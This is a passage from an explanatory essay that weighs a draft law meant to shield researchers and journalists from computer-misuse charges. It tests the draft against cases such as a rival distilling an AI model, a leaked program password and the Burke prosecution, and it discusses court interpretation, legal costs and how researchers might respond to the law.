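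The rival is harder to exclude than the table suggests. It could write a convincing test plan, which would count as some evidence of evaluation. The developer would then have to prove that the rival broke a condition, and the best evidence, the training data for the rival's new model, would be on the rival's computers. It would help the developer if the rival had collected millions of answers, because the rival would have to explain why an evaluation needed so many. The rival would also lose any protection for returning after a ban if it had used thousands of accounts under false names. The developer could close the accounts while it argued about the rest.

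Draft B gives the right result for the rival only because it leaves the developer free to sue and to close accounts. Under U.S. Department of Justice policy, breaking terms of service is not enough for a federal charge, so a distiller might face little risk of prosecution under the CFAA even if it never claimed to be doing research.

### What the count leaves out

The clause had an unfair advantage because its wording was chosen with these eight disputes in mind. The phrase "supplied with a product", for example, closely fits the Modern Solution password. A better test would use cases the drafter had never seen, ideally chosen by someone who expected the clause to fail. The score also depends on the mix of cases. A law that protected anyone who said the word "research" would get six of the eight right and beat both A and B, even though it would have protected the people who took Uber's 57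 million records. Counting correct results gives that mistake the same weight as leaving one journalist exposed.

Courts might also read the clause's words differently. One judge might decide that "reasonably necessary" allows one screenshot, and another that it allows a hundred. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, but the Supreme Court did not decide until 2021 whether misusing permitted access violated it. The model clause has more undefined terms than the CFAA phrase at issue in that case. A judge might decide that a password inside a program file was not "supplied with" the program because the maker never meant customers to see it.

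The table also shows only who should win, and winning can be expensive. The clause makes accusers prove more, but it doesn't stop a search or pay for a lawyer. Theranos never sued Shultz, but his parents still had large legal bills. When prosecutors first charged Burke, his lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that Burke was "financially ruined and professionally devastated". The FBI still had many of the items it took from his home and office more than two years after the search.

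The clause would also change what people did only if they trusted it. A five-paragraph clause with exceptions might confuse researchers as much as the copyright law on digital locks has, and a university lawyer could still advise against a project that the clause clearly protects. Repeating the earlier surveys before and after such a law took effect would show whether fewer people abandoned their work.
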